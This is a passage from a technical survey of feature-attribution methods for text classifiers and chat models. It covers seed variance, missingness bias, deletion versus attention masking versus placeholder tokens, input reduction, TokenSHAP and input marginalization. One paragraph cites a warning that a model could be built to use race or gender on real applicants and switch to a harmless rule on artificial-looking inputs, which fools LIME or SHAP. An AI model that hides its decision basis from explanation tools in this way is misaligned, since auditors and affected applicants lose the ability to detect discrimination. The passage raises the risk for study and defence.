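The expectation is plausible for some users. Hase and colleagues mention people who want to confirm that a decision was based on acceptable factors, or to dispute it. Someone denied a loan could reasonably object if the reasons given depended on the order of the training examples. But a developer looking for faults in a deployed model may want to see exactly the behaviour that the seed produced, because customers will be using that particular model.

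In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) reason that two models with identical predictions should receive identical attributions. They base this on implementation invariance, a condition from the paper that introduced integrated gradients. But that condition concerns models whose outputs are equal for all inputs. Two classifiers can agree on every ordinary review and still differ on reviews with missing words, and then their perturbation-based scores should differ too.

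### Whether pretraining makes broken text familiar

Pretraining seems to weaken the premise that altered inputs are out-of-distribution. BERT learned to fill in mask tokens before anyone fine-tuned it on reviews, and chat models learned from large collections of text that include headlines, notes and unfinished sentences. A masked review is still out-of-distribution under Hase and colleagues' definition, because for a fine-tuned model the definition is based only on the fine-tuning data. But pretraining may still make the model's output on that review reliable.

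BERT's pretraining on masked text could help, because the model has learned to represent "The film is [MASK]" as a sentence with a missing word, and the classifier built on top might handle that representation sensibly. But pretraining never taught BERT which sentiment label to give such a sentence. Hase and colleagues' word classifier is an extreme case, since a lone mask token also lacks the surrounding words that BERT normally uses to predict the missing word.

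McCoy and colleagues' results show that models fine-tuned on the same data can behave very differently on new inputs, even when the language is familiar. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on the HANS pairs in which subject and object swap places, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Pretraining had surely exposed BERT to sentences as simple as "The doctor visited the lawyer", but fine-tuning hadn't determined how the model would classify such a pair.

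In the same experiment, accuracy was reasonably consistent across the copies in five of the six main HANS categories. For example, all copies scored between 99% and 100% on pairs where a passive sentence really did imply its active version. The shortcut of counting shared words gives the correct answer there, so the training data in effect determined the answer whatever the seed. The seed can therefore affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs, but whether it does depends on whether what the model learned carries over to them. HANS also contains no texts with missing words, so these figures can't be used to estimate how large the effect is for attributions.

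The definition is harder to apply to chat models. Their developers fine-tune them on many kinds of task, and users send them truncated and misspelt prompts every day. A prompt with one word deleted may be well within the range of these inputs, but one with half its words replaced by "[MASK]" is probably not.

### How much attributions vary with the seed

Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of text classifiers and directly compared their attributions. The classifiers in each pair differed only in the initial weights of the layers above the pretrained encoder, the part that turns text into internal representations. The researchers used four encoders from the BERT family and four datasets. The two classifiers in a pair agreed on the label for 88% to 98% of the test texts. For those texts, the researchers took the 25% of tokens with the highest attribution scores from each classifier and computed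 the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either, or 100% for identical sets.

| Attribution method | Two trained models | Trained model and the same model with its top layers reset |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, with an unknown-word token as placeholder | 65% | 29% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |

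The figures are averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. For sets of equal size, a similarity of 65% means that they share about four in five top tokens.

Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each token's embedding. SmoothGrad averages them over slightly noisy copies of the input. Neither method removes any words, but their attributions varied with the seed about as much as SHAP's did. In one film review that both models labelled positive, plain gradients ranked "substance", "coloring" and "movie" among the top six tokens for one model, and "heart" and "suspense" among the top six for the other. The two lists shared only two tokens, and altered text can't have caused the difference because plain gradients use the original review.

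The column for reset models supports Hase and colleagues less than it first appears to. SHAP's similarity fell from 65% to 29% when the researchers replaced the trained top layers with random ones, so training had a large influence on its scores. Resetting the layers made no difference for plain gradients. Of the four methods, only SHAP's scores clearly depended on what those layers had learned, even though it uses placeholders.

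Later work also found that seeds affect explanations, but it didn't isolate missing words as the cause. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that copies of CamemBERT, a French model similar to BERT, could have similar accuracy and give the same prediction for a text but receive different explanations. A logistic regression on linguistic features didn't have this problem, but it was less accurate. Watson and colleagues found in 2022 that SHAP and integrated gradients can vary significantly with the initial weights and the order of training examples, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). Explanations may be more stable when they use larger features, such as sentences. In *More Than Words* (2021), SHAP picked the same top quarter of sentences for two BERT models in 53% of IMDB reviews.

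All these text models are small by current standards. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies for each dataset, which would be infeasible for a frontier chat model. A cleaner test of the premise would measure how much the copies' outputs differ on original texts and on the same texts with words removed. If they differed no more on the altered texts, the seed would still affect attributions, but out-of-distribution inputs wouldn't be the cause.

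### Odd behaviour is still the model's behaviour

Seeds also matter because words can be redundant. Zafar and colleagues note that several words in a review may point to the same label, so copies of a model trained from different seeds can come to rely on different words, one on "heart" and another on "substance". Faithful explanations of the two copies should then differ. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes more generally that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models. It cites a finding that models with nearly identical accuracy can give the same feature opposite-sign scores. An attribution unaffected by the seed would therefore sometimes be unfaithful to the model it explains.

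This weakens the expectation in Hase and colleagues' argument, but not the whole argument. A preference for "heart" over "substance" affects how the model handles ordinary reviews, whereas its output for a lone mask token affects only the explanation, unless users submit such inputs. They might, since a classifier that reads redacted documents will often receive text with gaps, and its owner needs to know how it handles them.

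An explanation can be wrong even when it is based on real model outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, warn that someone could design a model to hide its use of attributes such as race or gender by exploiting its behaviour on altered inputs. Such a model could use race for every real applicant and switch to a harmless rule whenever the input looks artificial. LIME or SHAP would then report the harmless rule, even though the model never used it to decide a real applicant's case.

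### Missingness bias

Training many copies of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers also look for problems in a single model. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the way features are removed. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term for images in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out random square patches covering half of each photograph, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares instead of what was left of the picture. The bias also made LIME explanations less reliable, as changing the fill colour altered the top-ranked regions almost as much as picking regions at random would have.

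Jain and colleagues found that the drift disappeared in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of tokens, when they dropped the tokens for the missing patches. The model had not been trained on images with dropped tokens, so this is another case where unfamiliar input produced sensible output. Jain and colleagues thought text was easier because one can simply remove words from a sentence. Sridhar and colleagues disagree, and list omitting words from a tokenised sequence among the removals that are often infeasible.

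Sridhar and colleagues define missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after features are removed. Let $q_k$ be the share of unaltered inputs that the model assigns to class $k$, and $p_k$ the share of altered inputs, where each feature has the same fixed chance of removal. Then

$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

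The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose a classifier labels half of all reviews positive and half negative. After random words become placeholders, it labels 80% negative and 20% positive:

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 \approx 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

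Jain and colleagues instead used entropy, which measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. When the original predictions are spread evenly, the fall in entropy equals the KL divergence. In this example, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50 nats.

The formula uses only the totals for each class. If every positive review became negative and every negative one positive, the shares would still be 50/50 and the measured bias would be zero. The formula also doesn't account for confidence, so a review that moves from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as one that moves from 0.99 to 0.01. The result depends on how many words are removed, so figures reported without a removal rate are hard to compare.

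A measured bias doesn't necessarily change the ranking of words. Suppose that covering any single word in a ten-word text lowers the output by 0.10 beyond the effect of losing that word. Every leave-one-out score is then 0.10 too high, even the score for "the", but the words are still in the correct order. Shapley values also keep the correct order if the extra effect depends only on the number of covered words. If covering all ten lowers the output by an extra 0.30, each word's value is 0.03 too high. The order changes when placeholders have a stronger effect in some positions or contexts than in others, and the formula doesn't measure that difference.

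### When a shift is a proper response

A model should sometimes change its answer when it loses evidence, but Sridhar and colleagues count any shift in the class shares after words are removed as bias. Suppose 500 of 1,000 comments are toxic because each contains exactly one insult, and a classifier labels a comment toxic if and only if it contains an insult. Removing each word with a probability of one half deletes the insult from about 250 of the toxic comments, so the classifier labels about 250 comments toxic instead of 500. The shares move from 50/50 to 25/75, a missingness bias of 0.13 nats, even though every label is correct for the altered text.

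Suppose instead that its task is to guess whether the original comment was toxic. Of the 750 comments without a visible insult, 250 originally contained one. If the remaining words give no clue, the correct probability of "toxic" is one third for each comment, so "not toxic" is still the best guess for all 750. The class shares are again 25/75, and even an ideal guesser has a bias of 0.13 nats.

The guesser's average probability, however, stays at 0.50, because the guesser gives probability 1 to 250 comments and one third to each of the other 750. The average stays the same under any removal rule that leaves the mix of original comments unchanged, because probabilities that use partial evidence correctly always average to the original share. So if the model is meant to treat missing words as unknown, a shift in its average probability is better evidence of a fault than a shift in the class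 counts. Even a shift in the average can be appropriate, though, if the goal is to learn what happens when the words are deleted.

Some changes in prediction are wrong on either reading. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan in which a classifier correctly detects a tumour. When they mask irrelevant parts of the image, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Similarly, a text classifier would be wrong to stop calling a comment toxic after some neutral words were removed but the insult remained. Jain and colleagues ask for a "best-effort" prediction from whatever remains. ResNet-50 fell short of that standard with just a quarter of the image masked, when its predictions were already largely irrelevant to the picture.

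A prediction that doesn't change when input is masked can also be misleading. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) show that the shape of a masked region can reveal the class of the object under it, as when a bird-shaped mask still suggests a bird. Placeholders in text could leak information similarly, since three mask tokens in a row suggest that the missing word was long or unusual.

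## Deleting words and inserting placeholders

Deletion, attention masking and placeholders all remove a word without replacing it with another word. How much each method disturbs the model depends on how the model was trained, so a method that suits BERT may not suit a chat model.

### Inside a transformer

BERT and today's chat models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, combines it with information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates the vector at every position with information from other positions. In the notation of Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, slightly adapted, one such update is

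$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i.$$

The vector $q$ belongs to the position that receives the information, $k_i$ and $v_i$ come from token $i$, and all three vectors have length $m$. The score $s_i$ determines the attention weight $\lambda_i$, and the position receives the weighted sum $o$.

Suppose one position in "The film is not bad" attends to only three tokens, with scores of 0 for "film", 2 for "not" and 1 for "bad". The table shows the attention weights before and after removing "not".

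| Input | "film" | Position of "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Attention masking | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Zero vector | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Placeholder with a score of 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Attention masking sets the weight of "not" to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to 1. The model does this in every layer, so no other position uses "not". Deletion gives the same weights except for the effect of position. It moves "bad" from fifth place to fourth, which can change its score. Masking leaves positions unchanged, which Hase and colleagues identify as the difference between the two methods. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, a 2025 paper on chat models, prefers masking because it preserves positions and because deletion requires tokenizing the text again.

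Replacing a token's vector with zeros doesn't remove its position from the attention calculation. In a layer that adds no constants, the token's $k_i$ and $v_i$ are zero, and so is its score. But a score of zero still produces a positive weight, because $\exp(0) = 1$. In the example, 21% of the attention goes to a position that contributes nothing, which reduces the contributions of "film" and "bad". BERT also adds a position vector to the zero vector, so its input at that position isn't zero even in the first layer. A placeholder token also receives attention, and it adds content of its own.

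After the first layer, the vector at a zeroed or placeholder position contains information from the surrounding words, and other positions can attend to it. In BERT, positions on both sides can do so, but in an autoregressive model only later positions can.

Huang and Chan offer a variant called fixed routing, which keeps the attention weights from the original text. In the example, the zeroed "not" would keep its weight of 0.67, and "film" and "bad" would contribute what they did before. This separates the effect of losing a word's content from the effect of the model redistributing its attention. However, the model would never produce this combination of weights and vectors by itself, so fixed routing creates an unfamiliar state inside the network.

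Attention masking can't fully remove the last token of an autoregressive model's input. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, and that vector still carries information about the last token even if no position can attend to it. Chat prompts usually end with formatting tokens that don't need scores. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that process both images and text, excludes those tokens from removal.

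### Which rules match the model's training

The table compares each rule with standard training.

| Stand-in for the word | Masked language model such as BERT | Autoregressive language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | Familiar if the shorter text resembles the training text | The same |
| Attention masking | Hides padding after short texts, but not words inside a text | Can hide padding, but normally not words inside a text |
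| Mask token | Common in pretraining, normally absent from fine-tuning | Normally absent |
| Unknown-word token | Rare, for characters outside the vocabulary | Rare or absent |
| Padding token | Present, but hidden from attention | The same, where training uses padding |
| Zero vector | Absent | Absent |
| Ellipsis | Present as ordinary punctuation | The same |

Even with BERT's mask token, how closely an input resembles the pretraining data depends on how many words are masked. Pretraining replaced about 12% of tokens with the mask token, so BERT was trained on many sentences with one masked word but few with four in five words masked.

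Training normally hides the padding token from attention. If an explanation method inserts padding and leaves it visible, the model has to process a token it had no reason to learn to interpret.

An ellipsis is a familiar placeholder, but it adds meaning. In "The film is ... bad", it suggests hesitation, and a model may have learned to treat it as such.

Deleting "not" leaves no sign that a word is missing, whereas attention masking leaves a gap in the positions, with words at one, two, three and five. That pattern is unusual, but in principle the model could use it to distinguish an incomplete sentence from a complete one.

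### Deletion creates a new sentence

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great". The result, "This movie great", is ungrammatical but still easy to understand. Deletion can also reverse an instruction, as when "Do not share my address" becomes "Do share my address". If a tokenizer splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", deleting the first piece turns a complaint into praise. A check for unfamiliar text would miss both reversals, because the results are ordinary English.

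Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. The method repeatedly deletes the least important word and rescores the rest, as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They used gradients instead of leave-one-out, which is slower, after finding that both selected the same words for removal. They also searched over several possible deletions at each step to find the shortest text that kept the prediction.

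One of their models answered questions about a paragraph. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is therefore 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Lower is better, so "did" would score as a better explanation than the entire question, which always scores 0.

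This was typical, with the shortest versions averaging 2.27 words for questions about paragraphs, 1.50 for the second sentence in an entailment task, and 2.30 for questions about images. Unlike the model, people often could not answer from the reduced question alone. On 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, crowd workers' scores fell from 80.58 with the full question to 31.72 with the reduced one for paragraphs, and from 76.11 to 40.60 for images. When workers compared the reduced text with text that had lost random words, they preferred each about half the time.

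Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence, since training had never taught the models to be unsure about fragments. They then fine-tuned the models to be less certain about reduced inputs. The average reduced question about a paragraph grew to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions. These models predate BERT, so the numbers are out of date, but the problem matters for any explanation that depends on a model's confidence in fragments.

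Another example shows how hard such confidence is to interpret. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph gave practice sites for both the Broncos and the Panthers. Deleting "Broncos" made the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.92 for the start of the answer and from 0.89 to 0.88 for the end. Leave-one-out would therefore assign "Broncos" almost no importance.

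Feng and colleagues consider this a failure of the model that leave-one-out correctly exposes. But deletion alone doesn't establish that the model didn't use the team name. It might use a name whenever the question contains one and still give the same answer when the name is missing. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would test this. If the answer changed to the Panthers' practice site, the model was using the name.

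### Deleting parts of a prompt

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, apply deletion to the prompts of chat models. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into tokens or longer pieces, and record the model's response to the full prompt.
2. Create one shortened prompt for each piece by leaving out that piece alone.
3. Add a random sample of other subsets, joining the remaining pieces together each time.
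4. Run the model on every shortened prompt and measure how similar its response is to the original one. The measure compares the words in the two responses and gives rare words more weight.
5. Score each piece by the average similarity when it is present minus the average similarity when it is absent, then normalise the scores.

The last step approximates the Shapley value only loosely. The Shapley formula gives each subset size the same total weight, but this step would give each subset the same weight if the sample contained every subset. Since far more subsets are of middling size, most of the evidence would then come from prompts badly broken by the loss of about half their tokens.

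Given "Name a that is not red", a chat model might guess that the missing word is "fruit" and answer normally, or it might respond that a word seems to be missing. The second response shares few words with the original answer, so "fruit" gets a high score. That score partly reflects how the model responds to incomplete prompts, which has nothing to do with how "fruit" shaped the original answer. If the model guesses the word and answers normally, "fruit" may get a score near zero even though the model used it to produce the original answer.

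Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words scored lower than the real ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be noise.

The test also couldn't reveal how deleting real words damages a prompt, because deleting an inserted random word repairs it. Horovicz and Goldshmidt list computational demands, sampling noise and the assumption that contributions add up as limitations, but they don't discuss prompts damaged by deletion.

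### Five rules compared on BERT and RoBERTa

Hase and colleagues compared five removal rules: deletion, attention masking, the mask token, zero vectors and sampled substitutes (with predictions averaged over ten draws). They used BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with a revised training procedure. The tasks were SNLI, judging how two sentences are logically related, and SST-2, classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. For each combination of model and task, they fine-tuned ten copies with different seeds. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured the drop in accuracy.

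Attention masking and the mask token cost the least accuracy. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by these margins at most:

| Model | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 points | 2.42 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 points | 4.72 points |

Other gaps were larger. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Sampled substitutes regularly did more than 10 points worse than the best rule. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion did up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking. Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token for models that haven't learned to handle missing words during fine-tuning.

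The results for zero vectors and the mask token fit the models' training. Both rules keep the text at its original length and add no real words, but only the mask token appeared in pretraining. The good result for attention masking is more surprising, since training normally uses it to hide padding, not words inside a sentence. It may work well because the hidden position receives no attention and adds no content, so the remaining words determine the prediction.

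### What lost accuracy measures

Accuracy works best as a measure of unfamiliar input when the rules being compared add nothing with an ordinary meaning, as with zero vectors and mask tokens. It is much less suitable for rules that sample substitute words, because a real word can be evidence for a different label.

Suppose that the words left in a review make a positive label 70% likely. A classifier that treats the gap as unknown will always predict "positive", and it will be right 70% of the time. Now suppose that a sampled word fills the gap. It is positive 70% of the time, independently of the true label, and the classifier follows it. The prediction is then right with a probability of

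$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

Accuracy falls by 12 points even though every text is fluent and the classifier processes every word correctly. Taking a majority vote over ten draws, with ties broken at random, brings accuracy back up to about 66%. This effect could therefore explain part of the gap that Hase and colleagues found for sampled substitutes, but the calculation doesn't show that it explains the whole gap.

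Deletion has a similar problem. If "not" is deleted from "not bad", the classifier should label the result negative, but the experiment compares its prediction with the original review's label. The correct prediction then counts as an error, even though the new sentence is in-distribution.

Accuracy can also stay high on text that is nothing like the training data. Input reduction is an extreme case. It stops removing words before the prediction changes, so the models were exactly as accurate on the reduced inputs as on the originals, even though the reduced inputs were often single words. Even when a removal rule preserves accuracy, the texts may be unfamiliar to the model and its confidence in its labels may be unreliable.

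### Likelihoods from an autoregressive model

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unfamiliar a text was by how low a probability the model itself assigned to it. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive model from Google. One was fine-tuned on the classification task, and the other was a general instruction-tuned model, trained to follow users' requests.

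The measure was negative log-likelihood, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{NLL}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The score rises when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. For each version of the model, the researchers calculated the score for 200 original sentences and set a threshold at the 99th percentile. An altered text counted as out-of-distribution if its score exceeded the threshold, so about 1% of the original sentences would count as well.

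The researchers then used an attribution method to find the most important tokens, and each removal rule replaced 10% to 50% of them in the sentence. For comparison, they also trained three language models as editors to rewrite the chosen tokens into fluent text that supported a different label. The table gives the share of altered SST-2 sentences above the threshold, averaged over the removal levels. Each range covers three attribution methods: gradient size, leave-one-out and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values).

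| Removal rule | Instruction-tuned Gemma-2b | Fine-tuned Gemma-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Attention masking | 62.6–80.9% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Text from a trained editor | 1.3–10.9% | 0.4–2.0% |

Three other attribution methods gave similar results. The rate for deletion reached 83.8% in the instruction-tuned model, while the highest rate under any rule in the fine-tuned model was 3.4%. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the fine-tuned model's rates reached 8.8%, but the instruction-tuned model's rates were again far higher for every rule except the editors.

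The share of sentences that exceeded the threshold after deletion depended on which tokens were deleted. It was only 19.9% when gradient size determined the deletions, compared with 81.4% for KernelSHAP. In the researchers' test of faithfulness, KernelSHAP did only slightly better than random choice on this model and dataset, so the 81.4% figure may be closer to what random deletion would produce.

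### How to read the rates

The rates near 100% for placeholders are less alarming than they look. If an unknown-word token almost never appeared in a model's training data, the model will give it a tiny probability in any context. Suppose a ten-token sentence averages 4 nats per token, and a placeholder with a probability of one in a trillion replaces one token. The placeholder contributes 27.6 nats, which raises the average to about 6.4. That could push the sentence over the threshold even if the placeholder didn't change the model's sentiment label.

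Attention masking leaves the text unchanged, but the model has to predict it from less context. If a model can't attend to "France" in "The capital of France is Paris", it should give "Paris" a lower probability. This raises the negative log-likelihood, so some of the 63–81% may reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar input.

Deletion may have an advantage if the measure is a sum over tokens, because a shorter text has fewer terms and its total can fall even as the grammar gets worse. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens would remove this advantage.

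The low rates for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to corrupted input, and cite earlier work in which fine-tuning weakened a model's general knowledge of language. But weaker knowledge of language could also make the measure useless for detecting out-of-distribution text. For two of the three attribution methods, none of the sentences with mask tokens exceeded a threshold that about 1% of the original sentences exceeded. Masking up to half of a sentence is unlikely to make it more ordinary. The fine-tuned model may have become poor at judging which texts are probable, in which case a low rate is weak evidence that its labels are reliable.

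### Why the order of the rules changes

Replacing words with the mask token was one of the two best rules for BERT and RoBERTa but one of the two worst for the instruction-tuned Gemma. The obvious explanation is that only BERT and RoBERTa were trained with mask tokens.

How a replacement rule ranks also depends on whether the test measures the fluency of the text or whether the prediction stays the same. An editor is designed to change the predicted label, so its text would do very badly on the accuracy test that Hase and colleagues used, yet it had the lowest rates for the instruction-tuned Gemma. Sampled substitutes should show a milder version of this pattern, because real words keep the text probable but some of them suggest the wrong label.

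The two studies also removed different tokens. Hase and colleagues chose them at random, whereas Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh chose those with the highest attribution scores. Neither study reports both accuracy and likelihood for the same model and removed tokens. Reporting both would show how much of the reversal comes from training and how much from the choice of measure.

### Rules in use on newer models

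Gemma-2b is much smaller than current chat models, which may handle broken text better. Comparisons of several rules on newer models are scarce. Sridhar and colleagues tested three on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, using questions from medical exams. They replaced each removed word with the string "UNKWORDS", dropped the tokens altogether, or used attention masking. They measured missingness bias, which concerns shifts in the model's answers, so their results can't be compared directly with the rates for Gemma. Across images, text and tables, they found that replacement methods, which for text meant dropping tokens, performed inconsistently, and that bias depended strongly on the share of features removed.

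"UNKWORDS" is an ordinary string of letters, not an unknown-word token, so a tokenizer will probably split it into several pieces. Replacing half the words in an exam question with it may therefore increase the number of tokens. The model may also interpret the repeated string as meaningful text.

Other recent papers usually pick one rule for removing words and justify it briefly or not at all. *Tracing the Evidence* replaces question tokens with the padding token. *DMDIntel* (2026), another attribution method for language models, replaces top-scored tokens with whitespace. Runs of spaces are common in computer code and formatted text, so whitespace is probably less out-of-distribution for a chat model than an unknown-word token, but it can change how the tokenizer splits the surrounding text.

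Huang and Chan replace tokens with zero vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. To avoid abruptly removing all top-ranked tokens, they choose tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. This produces more varied combinations, but each chosen token still becomes a complete zero vector, an input the model never received in training. They also note that a partly zeroed prompt can change the output more than a completely zeroed one, so the effect of zeroing doesn't necessarily grow with the amount of text removed.

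*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) makes the strongest claim for a placeholder. It replaces "green" with "[MASK]" in "He is a green hand", an idiom for a beginner, and states that this removes the word's meaning without introducing out-of-distribution artefacts. The results for instruction-tuned Gemma-2b give reason to doubt this, since over 93% of sentences with mask tokens exceeded the threshold. Those rates may not hold for other models, and they measure how improbable the text is rather than whether it distorts the model's answers. The claim still needs to be tested on the models in question, because a chat model may respond to "[MASK]" by trying to fill in the blank. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* advises comparing results only when they come from identical alterations, so scores obtained with padding in one study and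 whitespace in another can't be used to rank two attribution methods.

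## Sampling likely words from a language model

Some methods replace a word with one that a language model samples based on the surrounding text. This is meant to avoid both broken sentences and meaningless placeholders, but the explanation's scores then depend on the language model as well as the classifier being explained.

### Input marginalization

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, replaced the question of what a classifier would do without a word with the question of what it would do if other words stood there. Their method scores word $i$ as follows:

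1. Cover the word with the mask token and run BERT, which gives each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap.
2. Keep the candidates with a probability above 0.00001.
3. Put each candidate into the text in turn and run the classifier on the result.
4. Average the classifier's outputs, weighting each one by the candidate's probability.
5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original output.

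The classifier never receives a mask token, because only BERT processes the masked copy.

Write $x_{-i}$ for the text with a gap at position $i$, $V_i$ for the candidates that pass the threshold, and $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ for BERT's probability of candidate $w$. The average output is

$$\bar f_i = \frac{\sum_{w \in V_i} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)}{\sum_{w \in V_i} p(w \mid x_{-i})},$$

and the attribution is

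$$a_i = \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} - \log_2 \frac{\bar f_i}{1 - \bar f_i}.$$

This is leave-one-out on a log-odds scale, with $\bar f_i$ as the model's output when the word is missing. A score of 1 means the original word doubles the odds of the predicted class compared with the average substitute.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier gives the full sentence a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the comma with the padding token lowers the probability to 0.890 and the odds from about 47:1 to 8:1, so the comma would get a score of 2.53. BERT's candidates for the position include "a", with a probability of 0.009, and "not", with a probability of 0.002. The classifier's output is 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not". "Not" changes the output far more than the padding token does, but it hardly affects the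 average because its probability is so low. If all the other candidates left the output at 0.979, the average would be 0.978 and the comma would score about 0.07.

The method can also score several words together. For two words, BERT first gives probabilities for the words that could fill one gap while both are empty, then for the other gap once the first is filled. The weight of each pair of replacement words is the product of its two probabilities.

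With the threshold at 0.00001, an average of 791 candidates per word remain, so averaging over them takes about 16,000 runs of the classifier for a twenty-word sentence, compared with 20 for deleting each word once. Raising the threshold to 0.001 leaves an average of 33 candidates per word, and the scores still have a correlation of 0.993 with those from the whole vocabulary.

### The first results

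Kim and colleagues compared input marginalization with "zero erasure", which replaces each word with BERT's padding token, token zero in its vocabulary. In their main test, they replaced words with samples from BERT, starting with the highest-scored word, until 20% of the tokens had been replaced. They then measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly and the area should be small. The area, averaged over 700 film-review sentences from SST-2, was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for replacement with an unknown-word token and 0.528 for zero erasure.

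They also used the sentiment labels that SST-2 gives to individual words. Across 500 explanations, words labelled neutral had an average score of 0.053 under input marginalization and 0.175 under zero erasure. This difference is hard to interpret without the average scores of the other words, because a method that shrank every score would also give neutral words lower scores. A second comparison avoids this problem by using only the ranking of the scores. In 100 sentences, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 72% of the positive words under input marginalization and 64% under zero erasure. But SST sentences average about 20 tokens, so ten tokens chosen at random would include roughly half the positive words.

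Both comparisons also measure plausibility more than faithfulness, since they reward agreement with human judgements about words. The alternatives were weak too. Kim and colleagues didn't test plain deletion or the mask token. They left out the mask token because it hadn't appeared in the classifiers' fine-tuning data, but Hase and colleagues later found that replacing words with it was one of the two best removal rules for BERT.

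In Kim and colleagues' example of reviews that call a film a bit disappointing, only input marginalization counted "bit" as evidence against a negative label. They explain that "bit" softens the criticism compared with stronger words such as "very". Replacing "bit" with a placeholder doesn't allow this comparison because a placeholder expresses no degree.

The scores also depend on which language model proposes the words. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT's word predictions on SST-2, without changing the classifier or the sentences, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. Fine-tuning on film reviews presumably raises the probability of "film" where general-purpose BERT would spread probability over other nouns, some of which change the sentiment.

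### Occlusion with language modelling

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, proposed nearly the same method in the same year. They subtract probabilities instead of log-odds:

$$a_i = f(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w).$$

They estimate the sum by drawing 100 words from BERT for each position.

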